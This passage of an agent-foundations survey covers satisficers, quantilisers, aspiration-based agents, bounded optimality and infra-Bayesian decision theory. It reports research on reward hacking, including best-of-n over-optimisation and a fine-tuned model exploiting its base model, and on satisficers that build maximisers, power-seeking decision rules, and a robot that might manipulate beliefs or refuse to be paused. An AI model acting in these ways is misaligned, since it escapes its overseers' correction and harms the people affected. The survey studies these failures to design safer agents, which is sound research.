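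Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version without a person. The same language model played both roles. As market maker, it gave an answer, its reasons and a probability. As trader, it wrote the argument that it thought would shift this probability the most. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers compared the accuracy of the last answer with that of the first. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

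| Models | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA | ETHICS (moral intuitions) | ETHICS (justice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Seven Qwen models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Four Llama models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The results behind these averages varied widely. The largest Llama model gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three gained about 1 point on average. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

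Comparing the last answer with the first does not show that the market caused the improvement, because a model might also do better by reconsidering its answer several times. All the questions had known answers, and the researchers assumed that both roles would act in good faith. They did not test whether a deceptive trader could lead the market maker to a false conclusion, which is the danger the proposal was meant to address. They found little previous work on the proposal apart from an earlier toy implementation.

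Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, studied a more conventional market, in which three language models each held part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question. The median price of the correct answer was almost $1 in the two easiest versions. It was 73 cents in a harder version and 50 cents, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest, where traders had to reason about what others knew about one another. Newer models did better in every version except the hardest. Letting the traders post public messages did not make prices significantly more accurate, and in 99% of the markets the traders, on average, held back information.

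## Bounded rationality and agents that do not maximise

Mechanism designers assume that an agent will maximise something and try to make the results acceptable. Theories of bounded rationality describe how agents decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power. They seemed to offer agent foundations both a realistic account of reasoners that cannot work everything out and an agent that stops when it has done well enough, and so has no need to go to extremes.

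Modelling bounded rationality and designing agents that do not maximise are separate aims. A chess program has limited computing power but still plays as well as it can, while a machine with unlimited computing power could find the best plan and choose a modest one. Simon's decision-makers combine the two, because they settle for less than the best option partly to avoid more searching.

### Simon's stopping rule

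Simon called this behaviour satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches that level. If Alice will accept any flat near her office for under $1,000 a month, she can stop looking when she finds one, without listing every flat in the city. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) adapts the rule to agents that must learn how good their options are. The agent tries actions at random until one has an average reward above the aspiration level, then sticks with the best action it knows.

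If the aspiration level is out of reach, the search may never end. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a version of satisficing that scores each action by multiplying its share of past attempts by its average reward minus the aspiration level. When every action falls short, this difference is negative, so trying an action more often lowers its score and the agent keeps switching. Simon expected people to lower their aspirations after repeated failure. The economist Reinhard Selten built a theory of such adjustments, in which people also deal with their most urgent goals first.

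People seem to satisfice even when they write software. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs that computer science students wrote for two economic tasks. The students had unlimited computing power and were graded on how well their programs performed, but none programmed the exact optimum. In the shopping task, some looked for a price below 800 when the best cutoff was 789.20. Independent judges found that about three-quarters of the programs followed Selten's pattern.

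### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

A satisficing machine might still be dangerous. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target. Turning itself into a maximiser is a simple way to reach almost any target, because in general

E[U | an agent maximises U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U].

A satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser unless others punish maximisers. Rewriting its own code to become one may be easier than following a complicated plan. It could also build a separate maximiser to do the work, which might keep going long after the satisficer reached its target.

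A commenter gave an example in which rewriting is the only way to succeed. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he gives her 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since it meets her target, so she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. If she first becomes a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, so she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

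Another commenter pointed out that Sally could decide at the start to refuse the first prize. That would save her from rewriting herself, but she would then be acting as a maximiser would. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no need to change. Armstrong's argument therefore shows only that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming or building a maximiser, not that it will do either.

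The stopping rule often permits very different actions. Suppose an agent wants an expected 9 paperclips or more:

| Action | Expected paperclips | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Run the paperclip machine | 10 | Rejects | May choose |
| Steal ten from a neighbour | 10 | Rejects | May choose |
| Build a paperclip maximiser | 1,000,000 | Chooses | May choose |

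A satisficer takes the first acceptable action it finds, or chooses among acceptable actions by some other tie-breaking rule. If running the machine and theft are both acceptable, a designer who wants it to run the machine has to supply a rule that favours doing so, and this may be as hard as writing a safe utility function.

Economists can often accept several possible answers. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2024) lets each player in a game choose any of their top few actions. It shows that there are equilibria in which all players but one make a best response and the remaining player makes at least a second-best response. This is a useful prediction about a group of people, but the designer of a powerful machine needs to know which acceptable action the machine will take.

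Capping the utility function doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents satisficing with a function that equals 1 above the aspiration level and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function maximises its chance of reaching the level. If the level is ten paperclips, the agent gains nothing from an eleventh, but it might use enormous resources recounting the first ten to raise its confidence from 99.99% to 99.999%.

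### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed replacing the aspiration level with a random choice among fairly good actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantiliser, as a formal version of satisficing. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability. For example, γ(a) might be the chance that a person would take action a.
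2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution γ. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser that considers only actions with nonzero probability under γ.

Suppose a trading program has 1,000 equally likely plans, and the most profitable one makes money by crashing the stock market. A profit maximiser chooses that plan every time. A random draw from all 1,000 selects it 0.1% of the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten most profitable plans, so it crashes the market 10% of the time.

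The proof of Taylor's safety bound is short. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. For an action it keeps, Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and for any other action, Q(a) = 0. (An action on the borderline may get something in between.) So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and no action has negative harm, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. For q = 0.01 and a base harm of 0.001, the limit is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If a crash counts as a harm of 1, the trading program's expected harm equals this limit. The limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which plans are harmful.

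*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy gives a better guarantee of this kind than quantilization. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, all the hidden harm might be in that action. Maximising a weighted sum of utility and similarity to human behaviour isn't enough for the same reason. An agent that does this usually settles on one action, and nothing limits how harmful that action is.

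Quantilisers also partly avoid the problem Armstrong raised. Building a maximiser may be a very good way to satisfice, but a quantiliser will rarely do it if people rarely would. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The bound limits how often it takes such steps, but not how much harm follows. If the base distribution comes from AI engineers, whose job is to build optimisers, such steps may not even be rare.

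### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound covers one decision, and repeated decisions can multiply the risk. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 0.001. A person would cause it by chance once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that decides afresh each time could take each action with probability 0.1, and so cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts. Quantilising once over whole plans would restore the bound, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a generalised version of quantilisation in multi-step problems.

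The assumption that harm is never negative excludes hidden benefits. Suppose 99% of actions do an unmeasured good worth 1, and the other 1% do an unmeasured harm of 99.1. The base distribution then causes an average harm of 0.01 × 99.1 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.001. But if the harmful actions have the highest measured utility, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses only from them and causes a harm of 99.1, nearly a thousand times the limit in the simple theorem. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey concludes that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. He thinks this is the right model for a fully general, autonomous system.

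A quantiliser gives up some performance for safety. If a person would find a brilliant solution once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten thousand. Lowering q improves performance, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that it may seem to help until the system suddenly fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilisation to agents with unreliable reward signals, leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

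Carey tested quantilisers on three simple tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for moving right. In another, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and in the third, a pinball player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the reward exploited it in all three and did worse on the real task than the quantilisers. But quantilisers clearly outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task the theory covered.

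A quantiliser also needs a source for its base distribution, and most of its safety comes from the judgement already present in the behaviour it copies. A uniform distribution offers little protection, because drastic actions need not be rare under it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers with uniform base distributions in its general argument that decision rules capable of serving many goals tend to seek power.

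The obvious alternative is to train a model to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a close relative of quantilisation that developers already use on language models. They train a model to earn reward but penalise it for diverging from a base model that has learned to predict human text. The penalty grows with the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the trained model and its probability under the base model. A quantiliser controls this ratio more strictly by capping it at 1/q.

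Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty can fail if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every program that might have produced the human behaviour in its data. One such program acts like a person until some unprecedented event occurs, then pursues reward by any means. It fits the data as well as the true program does. If it is only ten bits longer than the program for a normal person, the imitator must give it about 1/1,000 as much weight. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could raise the chance of this reward-seeking behaviour to about 10%, even though no person in the data would ever act that way.

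More data helps very little. It rules out programs that wait for events that have already happened, but there are always events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned a language model and found that it exploited the base model's reluctance to rule out simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact version requires too much computation to run.

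*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the best. This is very similar to quantilising with q = 1/n, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. The paper shows that true quality can rise with n up to a threshold and then fall, as the method increasingly selects answers that score well without being good. Under the paper's assumptions, quality changes direction at most once, so developers can search for the threshold if they can measure true quality.

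### Aspirations in place of utilities

A quantiliser still ranks actions by a utility function that may be wrong. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to avoid using a utility function. Its agents receive aspirations, which are acceptable ranges for measurable quantities. For example, people might ask a climate-managing system to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Unlike Simon's aspiration level, such a range can have an upper limit, and the agent is not designed to seek more than the range requires.

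*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for meeting a target, or aspiration, on average without maximising. The agent works backwards to find which average results are possible from each situation. It then chooses actions that keep the aspiration within reach, and updates the aspiration after each step. Suppose a robot should buy ten apples on average from two shops. It can buy one bag of 3 or 8 at the first shop and at most one bag of 5 at the second. If it buys 3, it can end up with no more than 8, so it buys 8 and aims for an average of 2 from the second shop. It achieves this by buying the bag of 5 with probability 0.4.

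If the aspiration is possible at the start, the algorithm is guaranteed to meet it on average, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. A robot that aims for 10 apples could therefore bring home 8 or 13 every time and never 10. The algorithm also requires an accurate model of a finite world in which no situation recurs.

Most aspirations leave the agent some freedom, which it can use to favour actions that change less or are easier to predict. These general criteria are meant to make an agent safer even if nobody can specify human values, but they are heuristics. An agent could still meet its aspiration by having another agent maximise something. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* treats that possibility as beyond the project's scope, so Armstrong's objection remains unanswered.

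The same introduction adopts the working hypothesis that nobody should let a powerful system maximise any function of the state of the world. Heitzig's more recent work comes closer to doing so. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design a robot that favours actions leading to more human power, though it chooses with some randomness. They define a person's power as

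log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where C(g) is roughly the probability that the person would attain goal g, with a discount for delay. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If each goal has only a 50% chance of success, this falls to log₂(8 × ¼) = 1 bit. The robot doesn't need to know which goals people actually have, and its objective gives extra weight to those with the least power.

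Heitzig and Potham argue that such a robot would have reason to follow orders and accept correction. However, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a forerunner of their paper, acknowledges that the robot might sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it, if this increased human power overall. Soft maximisation does not remove these familiar dangers of maximisation.

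### The best program for a limited machine

Other theories of bounded rationality keep maximisation but change what the designer maximises over. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging an agent by its whole program, including the time it spends thinking. A program is bounded optimal for a machine M and a class of environments E if it is

argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

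where V is the expected utility of running program l on that machine in those environments.

Suppose letters pass a sorting machine at one per second. A careful program sorts 99% of the letters it reads correctly but needs two seconds for each, so it misses every other letter and sorts 1,782 correctly in an hour. A quick program needs one second per letter and is 90% accurate, so it sorts 3,240 correctly. The quick program is better on this machine, but if the machine ran programs twice as fast and letters still arrived at one per second, the careful program would be better, with 3,564 sorted correctly.

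Exactly optimal programs are hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, on a machine some constant factor faster, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. For example, an agent that doesn't know when it must answer can repeatedly solve its problem from scratch, with time limits of one second, then two, four, eight and so on. If someone interrupts it just before the fifteenth second, its last complete answer took four seconds. A machine four times faster therefore always makes up for not knowing the deadline.

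Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and other cognitive scientists developed resource-rational analysis, which applies a similar idea to people. It looks for the mental strategy with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the time and effort spent thinking, so a habit that looks careless may be the best strategy for a limited mind. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, and each hunch Alice consults is right 70% of the time. Following one hunch is worth 7 on average, and following the majority of three independent hunches is worth 7.84. If each hunch takes time and effort worth 1, she does better with one, because 7 − 1 is more than 7.84 − 3.

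Agent foundations researchers often cite these ideas, but few of the field's theorems build on them. One reason is that the definition of bounded optimality shifts the hard problem from the agent to its designer, who must search an enormous set of programs. That search is usually harder than the agent's own task. The best program also depends on the particular machine and environments, as it did for the letters, so there are few general theorems. And a designer who could write down the right utility function and the right distribution of environments would already have solved much of alignment. Bounded optimality doesn't limit how ambitious an agent's goals are, so a bounded-optimal agent with the wrong goal would pursue it as effectively as its hardware allows.

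One clear attraction of the approach for embedded agents is that the designer compares whole programs from outside, so the agent never has to work out what would happen if it took the five dollars when it is certain to take the ten. But the approach doesn't tell an agent how to reason when it designs a successor or changes its own code, since the agent is then the designer and has the same limits. Logical induction and the theory of bounded inductive agents start with the reasoner instead, and require only that it stop making mistakes that some efficient rival could keep exploiting. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe their main results as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the economists' claim that nobody can reliably beat the market.

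Researchers have found more use for limited rationality in models of people. A chess player who misses a winning move probably didn't want to lose, and we can explain the mistake by modelling how far ahead people can look, without assuming a strange goal. Such a model supplies some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed we need to infer goals, however much behaviour we observe. In 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled people as planning only a little way ahead to infer their goals even from plans that failed. Heitzig and Potham rely on a similar model when they measure people's power. If Alice would never work out the code to a door, their robot does not count the room behind it as within her reach, even though a perfect planner in her place could get in.

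## Decisions without a single probability

In theories of bounded rationality, agents may be unable to maximise. Another branch of economics keeps maximisation but doesn't require an agent to assign a single probability to every event. Researchers in agent foundations borrowed this idea for agents that are too small to describe the world they live in. The resulting theory, infra-Bayesianism, dates from 2020, and its main theorems about learning came several years later.

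### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg considered how people would choose between bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random:

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | ⅓ | $33 |
| B | Black | 0 to ⅔ | $0 |
| C | Red or yellow | ⅓ to 1 | $33 |
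| D | Black or yellow | ⅔ | $67 |

People usually prefer A to B and D to C, choosing the bet with known odds each time. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. If b is the probability of black, preferring A to B requires b < ⅓, but preferring D to C requires ⅔ > 1 − b, or b > ⅓.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that allows both choices. The agent has a set K of probability distributions and chooses the act f that maximises

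min E_p[u(f)], over all p in K,

which is its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. If K contains every possible mixture of black and yellow, and utility is proportional to money, the last column of the table gives the value of each bet. The agent prefers A to B and D to C.

This rule, called maxmin expected utility, violates independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixing lotteries. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you get bet A or a $100 bet on yellow. In the worst case, there are no yellow balls and you win one time in six, so the mixture is worth $17. If the toss instead decides between bet B and the bet on yellow, you win one time in three whatever the proportions, so the mixture is worth $33. The agent prefers A to B, but mixing each with the same third bet reverses its preference. The bet on yellow hedges B because it does well when B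 does badly.

Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore apply independence only when the third option is worth the same whichever ball comes out, since such an option cannot hedge anything. They also assume that an agent indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. They keep completeness, so the agent can rank any two bets. Its preferences would be incomplete if it ranked two bets only when every distribution in K gave the same ranking.

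Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, ask when a set of probabilities can justify someone's valuations. In their example, a fund manager chooses among three assets, and global warming will have one of two long-run effects. One asset pays 1 in the first case and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third pays 0.4 in both. Under any single probability, one of the risky assets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so no Bayesian would choose the safe one. But if the manager thinks only that the first case has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest expected value of each asset is 0.4, and she can defend choosing the safe one.

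A trader could not exploit her by buying both risky assets from her for 0.41 each, or 0.82 for a pair that always pays 1. She values the assets together, and selling one for 0.41 would lower the worst-case value of what she holds from 1 to 0.81. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that some set of probabilities justifies a list of valuations if and only if every portfolio that sells short at most one asset pays at least its cost in some case. For a single probability to justify the list, this must hold for portfolios with any number of short sales.

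### A prior that omits the truth

Each hypothesis in a standard Bayesian learner's prior describes the whole environment. Learning theorists call the setting realizable if the prior gives the true description any positive probability. The learner's predictions then eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. An embedded agent such as Emmy is almost never in a realizable setting, because her world contains her and perhaps other agents more complex than she is.

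*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, from an introductory sequence by Brittany Gelb, uses coin flips to illustrate the problem. A learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, this probability approaches ½, which is a reasonable forecast even though the learner has missed the pattern.

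Now suppose the flips come up one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, the learner has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. At the end of every run, it gives a probability of about two-thirds to the outcome that is about to stop appearing. More data never corrects this, because the learner's prior did not include the true pattern.

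A commenter doubted that a learner must always be able to compute its hypotheses. For example, an unknown function might report either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group of points with no connections between them. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart by asking about a network where every point is connected to every other. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it is very unlikely anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn from and that also included an exact description of the universe.

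### Hypotheses about part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. Its simplest hypotheses are closed, convex sets of probability distributions, known as credal sets. The hypothesis "every other bit is 0", for example, is the set of all distributions over bit sequences that fit this pattern. The process that generates the other bits may be too complex for the agent to describe, but the true distribution still belongs to the set.

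When the agent can act, a hypothesis gives a set of distributions for each policy. A household robot might have fairly exact probabilities for how a cup will move when pushed, but only a range of possibilities for what the people around it will do. The robot chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward, as if an opponent picked the distribution. Diffractor calls this imaginary opponent Murphy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. If the true environment belongs to the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value.

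Gelb's introduction gives an example involving a skilled predictor called Omega. There are two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and Omega chooses which one to ask. The player can decline or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Whichever question he gets, one answer seems at least 50% likely, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and takes the bet. But Omega knows how he would answer each question. Three-quarters of the time, he would get at least one wrong, and Omega asks him a question he would get wrong. Bob loses an average of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = 47.5 cents a round.

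Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega's choice might depend on the true answers. For any pair of answers she might give, one of these ways costs her 47.5 cents on average, so she declines to bet. If she had a coin that Omega could not predict, she could answer at random and expect to gain 5 cents. Diffractor does not assume that agents have such a coin, because a real machine's random number generator may be biased, or something else in the world may read it.

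### Updating without abandoning the plan

The maxmin rule has difficulty with new information. In Diffractor's example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them:

- In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

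The agent should say "tails" when the coin lands tails, since this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. That contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Its expected reward before the toss then depends on what it plans to say if the coin lands heads:

| Plan for heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
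| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Among deterministic plans, the best is to say "tails" either way. If the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment and forgets the rest, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The two answers then look equally good, so the agent may abandon its plan.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping the rewards the agent would have expected if the coin had landed tails. After an observation, each member of the set is a pair (m, b). Here m gives the remaining outcomes their original probabilities, without scaling them up to total 1, and b is the expected reward from the cases that didn't happen. The value of a plan with reward f(x) in outcome x is

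min [Σ m(x) f(x) + b], over all pairs (m, b).

In the example, b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, and the probability of heads stays at 0.5. The calculation after the toss is therefore the same as the one in the table, so the agent says "tails". Like the Caprice rule, this method violates Gustafsson's decision-tree separability, because the agent's choice depends on what it would have earned after tails.

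### Environments that depend on the policy

In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take a second box as well. The second box always contains $1,000. An infra-Bayesian agent can represent this with two environments, one for each prediction. Without further changes, an agent following the maxmin rule takes both boxes, because the opaque box is empty in the worse environment.

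Diffractor's solution, the "Nirvana trick", gives the agent an infinite reward whenever its action contradicts the prediction. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he always picks an environment where the prediction is correct. Taking one box is then worth $1 million and taking both $1,000, so the agent takes one. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, also from Gelb's sequence, gets the same result by letting probabilities add up to less than 1. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction and adds nothing to the agent's expected loss, so Murphy gains nothing from a false prediction.

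The same method recommends paying in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Standard causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing, because the coin has already landed heads when the agent decides.

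The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do this should get $1 million. But Murphy can choose the environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. The large box is then empty, so the agent never faces a full one and nothing contradicts the prediction. Every policy therefore appears to lead to an empty box.

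Gelb's sequence identifies a condition, pseudocausality, that excludes this case. Roughly, any worse policy must differ from the best one in some situation that can arise under the worse policy. When this condition holds, the best policies for the infra-Bayesian model are also best for the original problem in the long run. A small error rate in the predictor also restores the right answer. If the predictor fills the box 1% of the time when it should leave it empty, the agent has a 1% chance in each round of being able to contradict a false prediction. The chance that it gets no such opportunity in 500 rounds is less than 1%.

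A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why a Bayesian could not handle such problems by choosing a whole policy in advance, as updateless decision theory recommends. The reply was that infra-Bayesianism's main advantage comes when the prior omits the true hypothesis, and choosing a policy in advance doesn't add it to the prior.

### Regret bounds

An agent also has to learn which of its hypotheses hold. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses an action a and sees the outcome. Each action has a fixed but unknown credal set K(a), and in each round an adversary may pick any distribution in that set. After N rounds, the agent's regret is

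N · max_a min_{p ∈ K(a)} E_p[r] − E[r₁ + … + r_N],

where rₙ is the reward in round n. The comparison is with the best reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the sets, which may be less than the best it could have earned in hindsight.

In one example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small city every day. Residents divide their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema in proportions that vary with the weather, the films on offer and the lights themselves. Standard bandit theory assumes either that each setting has a fixed distribution of rewards or that rewards vary with the setting in a regular way, such as linearly. Kosoy assumes only that the total number of leisure trips has a fixed average, as does the traffic on a road that crosses the routes to the beach and the cinema. Total regret over N days grows roughly in proportion to √N, so the average regret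 per day approaches zero. The general theorem covers hypotheses in which the unknown quantities enter such constraints linearly.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) drop the linearity assumption. They still assume that at least one hypothesis always allows what the environment does, but the environment may react to everything the agent has done. They define a coefficient that measures how much regret an agent must risk when it cannot easily tell its hypotheses apart. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the agent's estimates improve, and good enough estimates are possible, regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T^p for some p below 1. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this.

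Their method for estimating outcomes imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward. Because the market sets its odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, no bettor can keep profiting forever, so the forecasts cannot stay badly wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues use much the same argument for logical inductors.

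For reinforcement learning with a fixed number of states and actions, Appel and Kosoy reduce the growth of regret from about T^(2/3) to √T, where T is the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, this lowers regret from about 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same rate.

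Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, removes probabilities and rewards altogether. A learner sees a situation x and predicts a set of possible labels α, and then sees the actual label y. The prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h(x),

where h(x) is the set of labels that the true hypothesis allows. For example, a program that compresses Python code might learn which symbols can come next. If it predicts too few, it may miss the next symbol, and if it predicts too many, it includes symbols that the rules of Python forbid. Mistakes of the second kind are harder to correct, because the learner never sees h(x) and a forbidden symbol's absence proves nothing.

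Kosoy assumes that there are finitely many labels and that the true hypothesis is one of those the learner considers. She proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes in N rounds stays below a constant, grows like √N or grows in proportion to N, depending on the set of hypotheses. In standard online learning, where each situation has one correct label, the √N case does not occur.

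### Objections

The most common objection to maxmin is that it is too pessimistic. An agent that considers every mixture of black and yellow possible will pay nothing for bet B, though as many as 60 of the 90 balls could be black. Diffractor replies that an agent does better than its worst case when nothing opposes it. Appel and Kosoy's stronger reply is that low regret on every hypothesis forces the agent to exploit favourable environments. If at least 50 balls are black and the agent considers that hypothesis, it must average nearly $56 a round over many draws, compared with $33 for betting on red.

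This reply is convincing when the agent has narrow enough hypotheses and many chances to learn. It helps less when the agent can make a decision only once, or when all its true hypotheses are vague.

A commenter on Gelb's sequence asked about minimising regret, as Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung had proposed for sets of weighted probabilities, instead of maximising worst-case reward. Kosoy and Appel's approach already uses regret to measure learning, but it compares the agent's performance with what it could have guaranteed. The reply was that minimising regret against the best choice in hindsight works poorly for learning agents. Kosoy and Appel cite a result that, for some problems, this kind of regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

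Another objection is that the maxmin rule cannot distinguish a set of distributions from its convex hull, because it depends only on the worst case. The hypothesis "the coin has two heads or two tails" is therefore equivalent to one that also allows a fair coin. An agent can avoid this by treating the two possibilities as separate hypotheses and learning which is true. It is less clear whether useful hypotheses about the real world can be simple enough to learn. A set that is too broad guarantees little, while a narrower one may need so much detail that the original problem returns.

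Appel and Kosoy's framework also limits the agent's goals, because the agent must be able to calculate its reward from its actions and observations. This excludes an agent that wants diamonds to exist whether or not it can see them. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2021, lets an agent care about which computations the universe runs. But it requires that running more computations never make things worse by the agent's standards, so the agent cannot regard a suffering mind as worse than no mind.

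The theory is also difficult to learn. The blogger adamShimi called the original posts "really dense", and their introduction now directs newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. In 2023, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the theory's general guarantees "pretty weak" but described the theory as a possible step towards better ones. The bounds from 2024 and 2025 partly address that criticism, but they apply to repeated choices and to environments with few states, and they reveal little about large neural networks. Kosoy expects infra-Bayesianism to be useful even if real systems only approximate it, just as Bayesian theory has helped people understand reasoners that are not exactly Bayesian.
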